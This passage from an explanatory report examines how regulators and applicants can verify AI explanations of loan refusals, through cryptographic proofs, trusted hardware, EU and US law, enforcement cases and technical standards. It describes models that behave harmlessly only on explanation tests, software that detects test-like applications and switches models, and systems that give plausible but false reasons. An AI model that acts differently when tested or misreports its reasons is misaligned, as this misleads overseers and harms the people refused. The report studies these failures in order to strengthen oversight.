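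These teams mainly study dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and none of them is assigned to check refusal letters. But their access matters for explanations because some evidence exists only inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Similarly, if an explanation component was trained to give plausible explanations, its training history would reveal far more than its finished output. Companies grant this access voluntarily unless a regulator has the legal power to demand it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

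### Proving a score without revealing the weights

With an embedded evaluator, at least one outsider sees the secret. Using cryptography, the owner can instead prove a statement about the secret without showing it to anyone.

The first tool is a commitment, a value the owner publishes that fixes the secret without revealing it. A good commitment is hiding, so nobody can read the secret from it, and binding, so the owner can't later claim that it contained something else. Some commitments also allow arithmetic on the hidden values. A toy version for the scorecard multiplies each weight by 7, adds 13 times a secret random number, and keeps the remainder after division by 1,009.

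| Scorecard entry | Secret weight | Secret random number | Published seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 600 | 21 | 437 |
| Years in job | 12 | 80 | 115 |
| Debts | −4 | 35 | 427 |
| Inquiries | −15 | 60 | 675 |

The refused applicant has one year in the job, debts at 50 percent and five inquiries. The bank can now prove the score of 337.

1. The bank publishes the four seals before any applications arrive.
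2. It applies the applicant's figures to the random numbers. The sum 21 + 1 × 80 + 50 × 35 + 5 × 60 is 2,151, which leaves a remainder of 133. The bank gives the applicant the score and this number.
3. The applicant does the same sum with the seals. The result of 437 + 1 × 115 + 50 × 427 + 5 × 675 is 25,277, which leaves 52.
4. The applicant seals the score of 337 using the number 133. The result of 7 × 337 + 13 × 133 is 4,088, which also leaves 52, so the score checks out.

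The applicant never sees the weights. For these seals and this score, only one remainder fits in step 2, so the number 133 reveals nothing about the weights that the score doesn't already. This toy example isn't secure, because a dishonest bank could easily calculate a different number that makes a false score fit. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that is easy to perform but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse.

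A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The system's outputs can still reveal its secrets, though. The scorecard has only four secret numbers, so four applicants with sufficiently different figures could pool their exact scores and solve for all four numbers.

A neural network's calculation involves more than sums, so proofs about it are more elaborate. Many proof systems encode the whole calculation as a polynomial and test it at a random point that the prover couldn't predict. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if the test point comes from 2^128 possibilities, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

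Kroll and colleagues proposed that agencies making official decisions commit to a decision policy in advance, then give each person a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy produced their result. They call the aim procedural regularity, meaning that the same rules, fixed beforehand, apply to everyone. An agency can't invent a new rule for each person, because everyone checks their proof against the same commitment. But an agency could still commit to an unfair policy and apply it to everyone.

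### Proving the explanation, and what it costs

Le Merrer and Trédan ended their paper by calling for provable explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav and colleagues, 2025) is, by its own account, the first work to provide them. The bank commits to its model, and a zero-knowledge proof then guarantees that the software correctly computed the explanation from that model. The method uses versions of LIME adapted so that the proofs require less computation, and it works for neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

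If a standard specifies the explanation method, an examiner can use such a proof to confirm that the bank followed it, without rerunning the method or seeing the model. The bank can still choose a convenient model before committing to it.

For the small models in the ExpProof tests, making a proof took at most a couple of minutes, and checking it took a fraction of a second. A large language model would require much more computation. The best current figures come from FlashProve, a prototype that proves a committed model produced a particular reply, described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the team's measurements on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each piece of text.

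| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Proving | About 72 to 94 times the normal computation per chip |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |

If a loan decision normally takes one cent of computing, the proof would raise the cost to less than a dollar, which a bank could easily afford. Storage is a bigger burden, at nearly 19 terabytes for a million applications. A LIME-style explanation would cost far more to prove because the proof must cover every altered copy of the application. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, proving 300 copies of 1,024 tokens each would take roughly 47 minutes on one chip without shortcuts.

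The proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. FlashProve's team proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean alongside the fast one. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A checker who only needs to know which model is running may be able to use methods that take less computation. *TOPLOC* takes compact fingerprints of a model's activations that tolerate small rounding differences between machines. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. However, the checker needs the model's weights to recompute the activations for comparison. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds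 on methods that keep a user's input private, and achieves some forms of verification by adding a few extra tokens of computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving a model's version as technically tractable and commercially useful, since it would let an auditor check whether the running model is the one that evaluators tested.

### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

Secure hardware offers much of this assurance with less computation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a scheme in which a security chip measures each stage of a server's startup and produces a hash of the result. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only if this hash matches the expected value, so the server can't read the data if someone has altered the measured software. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* dates the scheme to June 2025 and describes a similar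 one from Google, in which a machine gets its credentials only after passing such a check.

Anthropic designed its scheme to protect users' data and the model's weights, but a bank could adapt it to explanations. An auditor would approve the program that calculates the score and the reasons, and the chip would attest that this program was running when the bank refused the applicant. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, and the applicant would need to see only the attestation.

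Checking a system with secure hardware depends on that hardware and on the companies that make and house it. Anthropic, which calls its work a sketch, writes that not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection and that for now it would rely on its computing suppliers to keep their data centres physically secure. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on who houses the equipment, which may justify its cost where the bank, the supplier and the checker distrust one another. For ordinary loans, secure hardware seems more practical.

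### A correct calculation of a misleading reason

Neither a proof nor a chip ensures that an explanation is faithful. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly on the altered copies of their data that LIME creates. A bank could commit to such a model and run ExpProof honestly. The proof would confirm that LIME had run correctly and identified loan payments as the main reason, even though the decision depended on gender. Similarly, if a language model writes a false reason for a refusal, FlashProve can still prove that the committed model wrote it.

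The inputs can be false too. A proof that the scorecard gives 337 for debts at 50 percent is still valid if the applicant's debts are really at 30 percent. The credit bureau could sign the figures it supplies, and the proof could cover the signature. The proof would then show that the bank used the bureau's figure, but not that the figure was correct.

These tools are better used to prove statements that matter directly to the applicant. The bank could prove, without revealing its weights, that the committed model would have approved the same application with debts at 30 percent. It could do this with the original scorecard, because the score would be 417. The vendor's network, which scored people mainly by neighbourhood and shopping habits, would give only 349 even with no debts, so the bank could not produce the proof.

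A second proof could cover what the letter leaves out. If the bank operates in 40 neighbourhoods, it could prove that changing the applicant's neighbourhood to any of the other 39 would not have changed the decision. That takes 39 more runs of the model, and someone other than the bank has to choose which facts to vary. If a regulator asks only about neighbourhood, a network that relies on shopping habits can pass.

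## Legal duties and what enforcement has achieved

A bank has little reason to prove anything about its model, or to let outsiders run it, unless a law requires it to. The main laws that apply when a bank refuses a loan are the EU's AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Some of the duties in these laws are easy to check, but others depend on words such as "meaningful" that courts and regulators still have to define.

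### Which words a checker can test

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. A system's provider is the company that makes it or puts it on the market. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to build high-risk systems that record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also design the systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output, and must supply instructions for use. The Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain.

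None of this directly gives the refused applicant anything, but the applicant has a separate right, described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects someone, that person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The GDPR already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated. Article 22 restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects, and generally lets people contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to information about the logic behind them. In the US, a lender that refuses credit must give its specific reasons.

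| Duty | Wording or content | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | "automatic recording of events (logs)" | Run the system and see whether it writes a log |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Little, until someone lists the events that matter |
| AI Act, Article 19 | At least six months of logs | Ask for a log from five months ago |
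| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions with certain contents | Tick off the items |
| AI Act, Article 13 | "sufficiently transparent" | Give loan officers a task, though the Act sets no pass mark |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Test readers, again without a pass mark |
| AI Act, Article 86 | "main elements of the decision taken" | Change each element named and rerun the application |
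| GDPR, Article 15 | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Compare the explanation with what the system did |
| US lending rules | Specific reasons for the refusal | Compare the letter with the calculation |

The AI Act specifies precisely what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A checker can mark each of these entries present or missing. For credit scoring, Article 12 only describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. A vendor could record "application scored" and a time, without the input, and argue that this was enough.

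Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A vendor whose network has no such ability could say that this requirement does not apply. The regulator would then have to rely on the general requirement that the system be "sufficiently transparent", and show that loan officers could not interpret the scores.

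### A right that may not cover any system yet

The logging and transparency duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The EU said it did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the countdown to the duties to begin only once the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19 and 86.

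A second provision, which may matter more in the long run, exempts systems already on the market before the new date until their design changes significantly. If the vendor sells one copy of its network in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, but private banks have no deadline. The bank in the running example adjusts its weights every quarter. The amendment does not settle whether new weights in an unchanged design count as a significant change, so banks with old systems will have a reason to argue that they don't.

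Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that dates the amendment does not mention are unchanged. On that basis, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole Act, apart from its outright prohibitions, so read literally, it removes every system now in use from Article 86. A court might read the text more generously, but for now a refused applicant in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR.

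Article 86 of the AI Act will eventually fill a gap in the GDPR. If a loan officer uses an automated score but makes the final decision, the decision may not count as solely automated, so the GDPR's Article 22 may not apply. Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. But it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so an applicant may have to find out how much the officer contributed to the decision before knowing which law to cite.

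### Who can demand what

| Who acts | What they can obtain | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority | Documentation, logs, training and test data, and sometimes source code | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
| EU AI Office | The same, plus explanations from staff and entry to premises | The same, plus daily payments until the company complies |
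| Data protection authority | Any information it needs for its tasks, including access to equipment | €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Applicant in a US court | Documents and testimony relevant to the claim | Actual losses, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages |

For large companies, the higher of the two EU figures applies. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion would risk fines of up to €300 million under the AI Act and €400 million under the GDPR.

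Market surveillance authorities check products on sale, such as toys and lifts, and under the AI Act they also oversee AI systems. For a bank's loan software, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The authority gets full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate.

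Source code is harder to get. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and that tests based on the provider's documents and data were not enough. Suppose the bank's software detects applications that look like tests and switches to a harmless model for them. The supervisor would first have to run the tests, which the software is built to pass, and then explain why the results were not good enough. Article 74 does not mention weights. Without a copy of the trained network, a supervisor cannot remove the explanation component to see whether the decision changes, so a vendor has an incentive to argue that weights are neither documentation nor code.

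The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has broader powers. It can order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, make them preserve data, copy records on site, question staff and seal premises. It can also appoint outside experts and recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, daily penalty payments could reach €5 million, or 5% of its daily turnover. But the Office supervises only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. If an AI developer sold a bank a ready-made loan assistant based on its own model, the Office would supervise the developer, while the bank would still answer to its national supervisor.

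Fines for refusing to explain a decision are also uneven. The Act sets a €15 million maximum for a list of breaches that includes providers' and deployers' duties for high-risk systems but omits Article 86. Each country must therefore set its own penalty for, say, a bank that ignores an applicant's request for an explanation. But the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any provision that applies to them, even one that isn't on the list.

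Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account when planning its work, according to Article 85 as quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. This duty does not require the authority to decide the complainant's case. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines to link the right to an explanation and the right to complain, so that people first ask for an explanation and then complain if it suggests a breach. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they decline to explain. Whether the first step works depends on what the explanation contains, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what explanations must contain under the GDPR.

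### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because she had failed an automated credit check by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to the law blog Recent ECL (2025). She went to the Austrian data protection authority to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and the dispute then went to court.

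An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. CK still did not get her explanation, and had to bring a further case in Vienna to have the decision enforced. The judge there did not know what the company had to hand over, and in February 2022 referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court answered three years later, in case C-203/22.

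The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, according to the ruling quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

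This gives a checker a much more specific standard than "meaningful". The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision fails the test even if the customer understands it perfectly. The court's suggestion is also easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can rerun the application with the different data.

Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed material to the authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. A bank can therefore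 no longer refuse an explanation just by calling its model confidential. But the judge needs to understand the material, and the applicant cannot argue about material that only the judge has seen.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to national judges, so its ruling did not explain why the check had gone against CK, and her case went back to Vienna. The ruling probably matters more beyond her case, because it binds courts throughout the EU. BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, which uses the same word for the same purpose. Courts seem likely to agree, though none has yet decided the question.

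### Earnest's drop-down menu

The Massachusetts case against the student lender Earnest Operations concerned false reasons more directly. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) shows that the $2.5 million settled claims of discrimination against Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants as well as claims about inaccurate letters. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing.

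The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a signed agreement between Earnest and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how Earnest's employees turned down applicants by hand. They picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models considered the applicant's education, including the type of degree, the school's rank and the average loan default rate of its former students, but some versions of the menu did not include all of these factors. According to the Attorney General, employees who could not find the right reason chose another one.

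Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons for its lending model's refusals. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work out what to put in the applicant's letter "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with variables and weights chosen by people. Rudin, in arguing for readable models, assumes that their reasons will reach the person affected. According to the Attorney General, however, Earnest's letters could omit an accurate reason because the menu of reasons had no entry for it. A checker could have found this fault without testing the model, by comparing the menu with the list of the model's inputs.

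The remedies go well beyond what US lenders ordinarily have to do. Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending, and it must be able to validate each reason on every notice. It must keep an inventory of its models with their training data, parameters and dates of use, and store each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used that prediction. A checker could use these records to rerun a refused application and compare the result with the notice. Earnest must keep documentation of its lending decisions for four years, whereas the federal rule for consumer applications generally requires 25 months.

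The agreement does not define "interpretable", so Earnest and the Attorney General could disagree about whether a scorecard with 400 terms qualifies. Earnest first reviews its own compliance and may choose whether to bring in an outsider. It then reports every year for three years, and the Attorney General can ask for raw data about Massachusetts consumers. No judge ruled on whether the notices broke the law, and the terms do not bind other lenders, though they would be unwise to ignore them. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the case among actions that states took as federal enforcement shrank, so how closely a lender's reasons are checked may now depend on where its customers live.

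### New York's missing notices

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a simpler duty on employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law does not require employers to give reasons for individual decisions, but it is still useful evidence for explainability norms because compliance should be very easy to check by looking for the audit results on the employer's website.

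For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices at 391 employers. Only 18 employers (4.6 percent) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3 percent) had posted a notice. They could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. They used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit might mean a breach, a tool outside the legal definition, or no tool at all.

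The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller covered it from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the responsible city department had missed, while the department had found one. One company may account for several of these potential breaches, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

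The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants were therefore often unaware that software had screened them. Employers were safer breaking the law completely, which left no sign that they had a tool, than partly complying with a poor audit that anyone could criticise.

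Penalties run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day's use of an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a year of use could cost more than half a million dollars. That might worry a small firm, but the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If the city finds only one breach in 18, as these figures suggest, the expected fine for a $1,500 violation is about $83.

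The city promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More reviews would help, as would a way to find out who uses a tool.

The EU's approach is better here, at least on paper, than New York's, where silence proves nothing. A provider that believes its Annex III system poses too little risk to count as high-risk must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database before putting it on the market. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. A provider that stays silent therefore breaks a rule that an inspector can check.

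### What a case needs

Enforcement after the fact generally needs someone to start a case, a record of what happened, an expert who can interpret that record, and a penalty large enough to matter. The table compares the three cases with the crash lawsuit against Tesla, in which a missing data file turned up years later.

| Case | Who started it | Record | Expertise | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
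| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The customer | The company held it and withheld the explanation | A judge unsure what to order | A favourable decision that the customer had to have enforced |
| Earnest | The Attorney General | Internal messages, policies and old menus | The Attorney General's office | $2.5 million and new procedures |
| New York City | Rarely anyone, since applicants often did not know | Usually none in public | City reviewers missed what state auditors found | Modest fines that seldom came into play |
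| Benavides v. Tesla | A survivor and a victim's family | On Tesla's servers, and recoverable from the car | The plaintiffs' experts and a hacker | About $243 million, under appeal |

A small penalty was not the main obstacle in any of these cases. In Vienna the customer persisted and won a judgment but still did not get access to the record. Few people would go through years of proceedings over a phone contract, so most such refusals probably never reach a court. In New York almost everything needed for enforcement was missing from the start, because people who don't know that software rejected them don't know they have grounds to complain.

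Earnest is the most encouraging case, though individual complaints seem to have contributed little to it. Its applicants could not have learned from their letters that a school's default rate had counted against them. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents that showed how employees had chosen the reasons. But the settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017. Anyone it had refused on that ground had presumably borrowed elsewhere or given up long before the settlement.

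The AI Act's larger fines will not solve these problems by themselves. A supervisor that can fine a bank €300 million still has to find out that the bank's letters are false, and the Act does not say how many bank files a supervisor should read. The required logs could help a great deal if they record the inputs and the reasons as well as the time.

### Testing decisions that really happened

Despite these failures, courts and investigators can examine the decisions a company actually made, which no test before sale can do. The disguised models that Slack and colleagues built would not fool an investigator who compares last year's refusals with the applicants' files, because hiding discrimination in real decisions would require the model to stop discriminating. The investigator still has to find comparable applicants, but the software cannot behave differently for the investigation, since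 its decisions are already in the log.

A court can also rule on a single refusal letter, whereas a certificate for a language model gives only an average rate. Both sides can call experts and argue about the refusal, and the judge can order the bank to produce the file. A bank that fails to find it may have to pay the other side's costs, as Tesla did.

Courts also define vague terms in ways that legislators could not agree on or did not foresee. Since C-203/22, lenders in the EU know that an explanation must describe what their system actually did. A standards committee might have taken years to reach the same conclusion, and companies could have ignored it.

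The remaining weakness is that cases depend on complaints. An applicant who gets an absurd reason may complain, but one who gets a plausible false reason will probably pay off some debts and apply again. An authority could instead rerun a random sample of refusals. If 2 percent of a bank's letters gave a false reason, a sample of 200 would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one. For each refusal, the authority would need the stored inputs, the version of the model used and the letter. Earnest has agreed to keep most of this material and to hand over data on request, but most banks have made no such promise.

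## Enforcement through production standards and protocols

An authority can rerun the applications a bank refused last year only if engineers built the software to store each application as it arrived. If they did not, a court order cannot recover the applications. Engineers make this choice before the bank buys the software, which is the main attraction of enforcing the norms through standards and protocols for production. Sweijs and Romansky suggest this route but do not develop the argument for it.

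1. The finished system reveals too little to a checker.
2. Design choices fix what anyone can later explain or trace.
3. Those choices leave evidence while the makers are at work.
4. Makers are fewer, and easier to reach, than the uses of their systems.
5. Rules should therefore bind production.

### How far the premises hold

A regulator can learn a good deal about what a vendor's finished network does by running it on thousands of invented applications. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that works for every program, but it does not rule out testing this one. But the regulator cannot tell from the network that the vendor trained its explanation branch to imitate old refusal letters, or that the vendor rejected nineteen other networks because their explanations were more awkward.

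Traceability depends almost entirely on design choices, because nobody can recreate a missing record. Explainability depends on them only partly, since a bank can add a LIME-style program to a network years after the vendor trained it, though the result may be poor. Some important choices also come after the model is finished. At Earnest, for example, the alleged fault was in the drop-down menu of reasons, which a standard covering only the model would have missed.

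Producing an AI system leaves evidence, and some of it is hard to explain away, such as a training set full of old refusal letters. But the vendor writes most of the records and can write them after the fact. A vendor that writes its design rationale the week before an inspection may well have a tidier file than one that kept honest notes during development.

The premise about numbers looks strongest for packaged software. If 20 vendors supply 2,000 lenders, and each lender refuses 5,000 people a year, an authority can visit every vendor but can't read all ten million refusal letters. The advantage shrinks if lenders build their own models. It may disappear with language models, because a bank that rents a model and writes its own prompt has made some of the choices that affect its explanations, and there could be 2,000 such prompts.

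The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the argument's. Traceability needs production rules because, without them, enforcers would later have no records to examine. Production rules can also make explanations much easier to check, but somebody still has to check the letters.

### Rules for planning, parts and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which a regulator intervenes. Management-based rules apply to planning, technology-based rules to the equipment or methods a firm uses, and performance-based rules to the result. One of its examples of management-based regulation is US food safety, where processors had to work out for themselves where contamination could enter and write a plan to control it.

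| Kind of rule | Version for the loan vendor | What a checker examines | How a vendor could comply without helping applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-based | Have a written procedure for designing and testing explanations | The procedure, and signs that staff follow it | Write the procedure and carry on as before |
| Technology-based | Include a component that logs inputs, model version and reasons | The component and a sample of its records | Log everything, including reasons that are false |
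| Performance-based | In 95 percent of test cases, changing a named factor must move the score as the letter implies | Test results | Tune the system to the test |

On their account, a technology-based rule suits similar firms, because one solution will fit most of them. A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Management-based rules suit cases where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

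The two norms suit different kinds of rule. For traceability, lenders need much the same log, so a rule could list the required entries. For explainability, a regulator can partly measure the faithfulness of the letters sent to applicants, for example by planting a known cause and checking whether it appears in the letters. Measuring whether applicants understand their letters requires testing people, and a standard for all high-risk AI would have to cover hiring software and exam marking as well as loans. A regulator will therefore probably fall back on management-based rules for explainability. IEEE 7001, which has yes-or-no tests for functions such as a "why" button, is closer to a technology-based rule.

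Management-based rules can change what firms do. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), studied about 31,000 US manufacturing plants, some of them in states that required plans for reducing pollution. Plants under those rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did, though the effect lasted only about six years. But these plants also had to report their releases in pounds, so anyone could see whether the planning had worked, and no comparable figure exists for refusal letters.

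### How a European standard gets legal force

Since 1985, the EU has used technical standards to supply the details that its product laws leave out, and the AI Act does the same.

1. **The law sets a broad requirement.** The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and be sufficiently transparent, with little detail on method.
2. **The Commission requests a standard.** It sent requests in 2023 and 2025 to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers and don't vote.
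3. **The Commission reviews the result.** According to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission uses a checklist under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible.
4. **The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.** Only then does the standard have its special legal effect, a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows it is presumed to comply, but only with the requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission's request to the standards bodies spells out.
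5. **The provider goes through a conformity assessment.** This is the procedure for showing, before sale, that the system meets the requirements. The provider then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.
6. **Market surveillance authorities check systems on sale.** They can still find that a system breaks the law, but they have to overcome the presumption.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a vendor that uses its own method must show that the method meets the requirement, without the benefit of a presumption of conformity. This gives most companies a strong reason to follow the standard.

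The fifth step is weaker than it sounds because, for credit scoring and nearly all the other uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its development process matched the documentation. No outsider has to examine the vendor's network before the bank uses it.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are subject to stricter rules. Their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (or equivalent specifications from the Commission). Otherwise they need a notified body, a private assessor approved by a national authority. A notified body may ask for the trained model and its parameters if other ways of checking have failed. A supervisor investigating the bank's loan software has no explicit power to request the model's parameters.

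### What EN 18286 asks for

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

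A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to try to make sure its products meet requirements. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered management systems for AI, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because its concept of risk differs from the AI Act's. EN 18286 is narrower in that the version sent out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines "quality" as meeting the legal requirements, not customers' expectations.

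Several clauses of that draft would help a checker. For each system, a provider must turn the law into requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. "The system shall be transparent" would not meet these criteria, but "The letter shall name the three factors with the largest effect on the score, compared with an applicant on the pass mark" might. The provider must also write test plans in advance, with numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results, and the tests must be reproducible.

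For traceability, the draft requires the provider to be able to identify each version of a system and link it to its instructions, its technical documentation and every customer that received it. A vendor that discovers a fault in version 3.2 should then know within the hour which banks are running it. The draft only recommends the link that an applicant would need. It states that a version "should be linked to" the versions of its components, such as specific models, and to other information, including datasets. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A vendor could apparently follow the draft without recording which training data produced the weights used to refuse the applicant, although other parts of the AI Act might still oblige it to.

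The draft also lets a provider describe expected changes to a system in advance, together with the data, tests and limits it will use to approve them. A bank that adjusts its weights every quarter could use this to show that each new scorecard went through the same tests. According to one note, the procedure identifies versions so that a regulator does not receive documents for a different version from the one it is examining.

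CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which carries comments from the European consumer body ANEC, says the standard turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified" and promises consumers stronger safeguards against misleading AI. The first claim seems right, but the second is less certain because the processes are several steps removed from the letter a loan applicant receives. An auditor could confirm that the vendor has a procedure for testing explanations, uses it and files the results, without learning whether an applicant who followed the letter would get the loan.

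The presumption is correspondingly limited. In the draft, it covers only the Act's article on quality management (except for one paragraph), the article on monitoring systems after sale, and one sentence about technical documentation. It does not cover the articles on logging and transparency, so a vendor that follows the standard perfectly gets no presumption that its logs are adequate or that loan officers can interpret its scores.

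### The standards that matter most are still missing

Other documents cover those two subjects. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is meant to support Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems, which Europe plans to adopt.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC listed prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 as unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was the first standard supporting the Act to be published, so prEN 18229-1 was still a draft at the end of July 2026. Neither document had been cited in the Official Journal when EN 18286 became the first standard cited there in October. ISO/IEC 24970 may never confer a presumption of conformity, since the 2025 draft classes it as a supporting standard and notes that not every harmonised standard is cited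 in the Official Journal.

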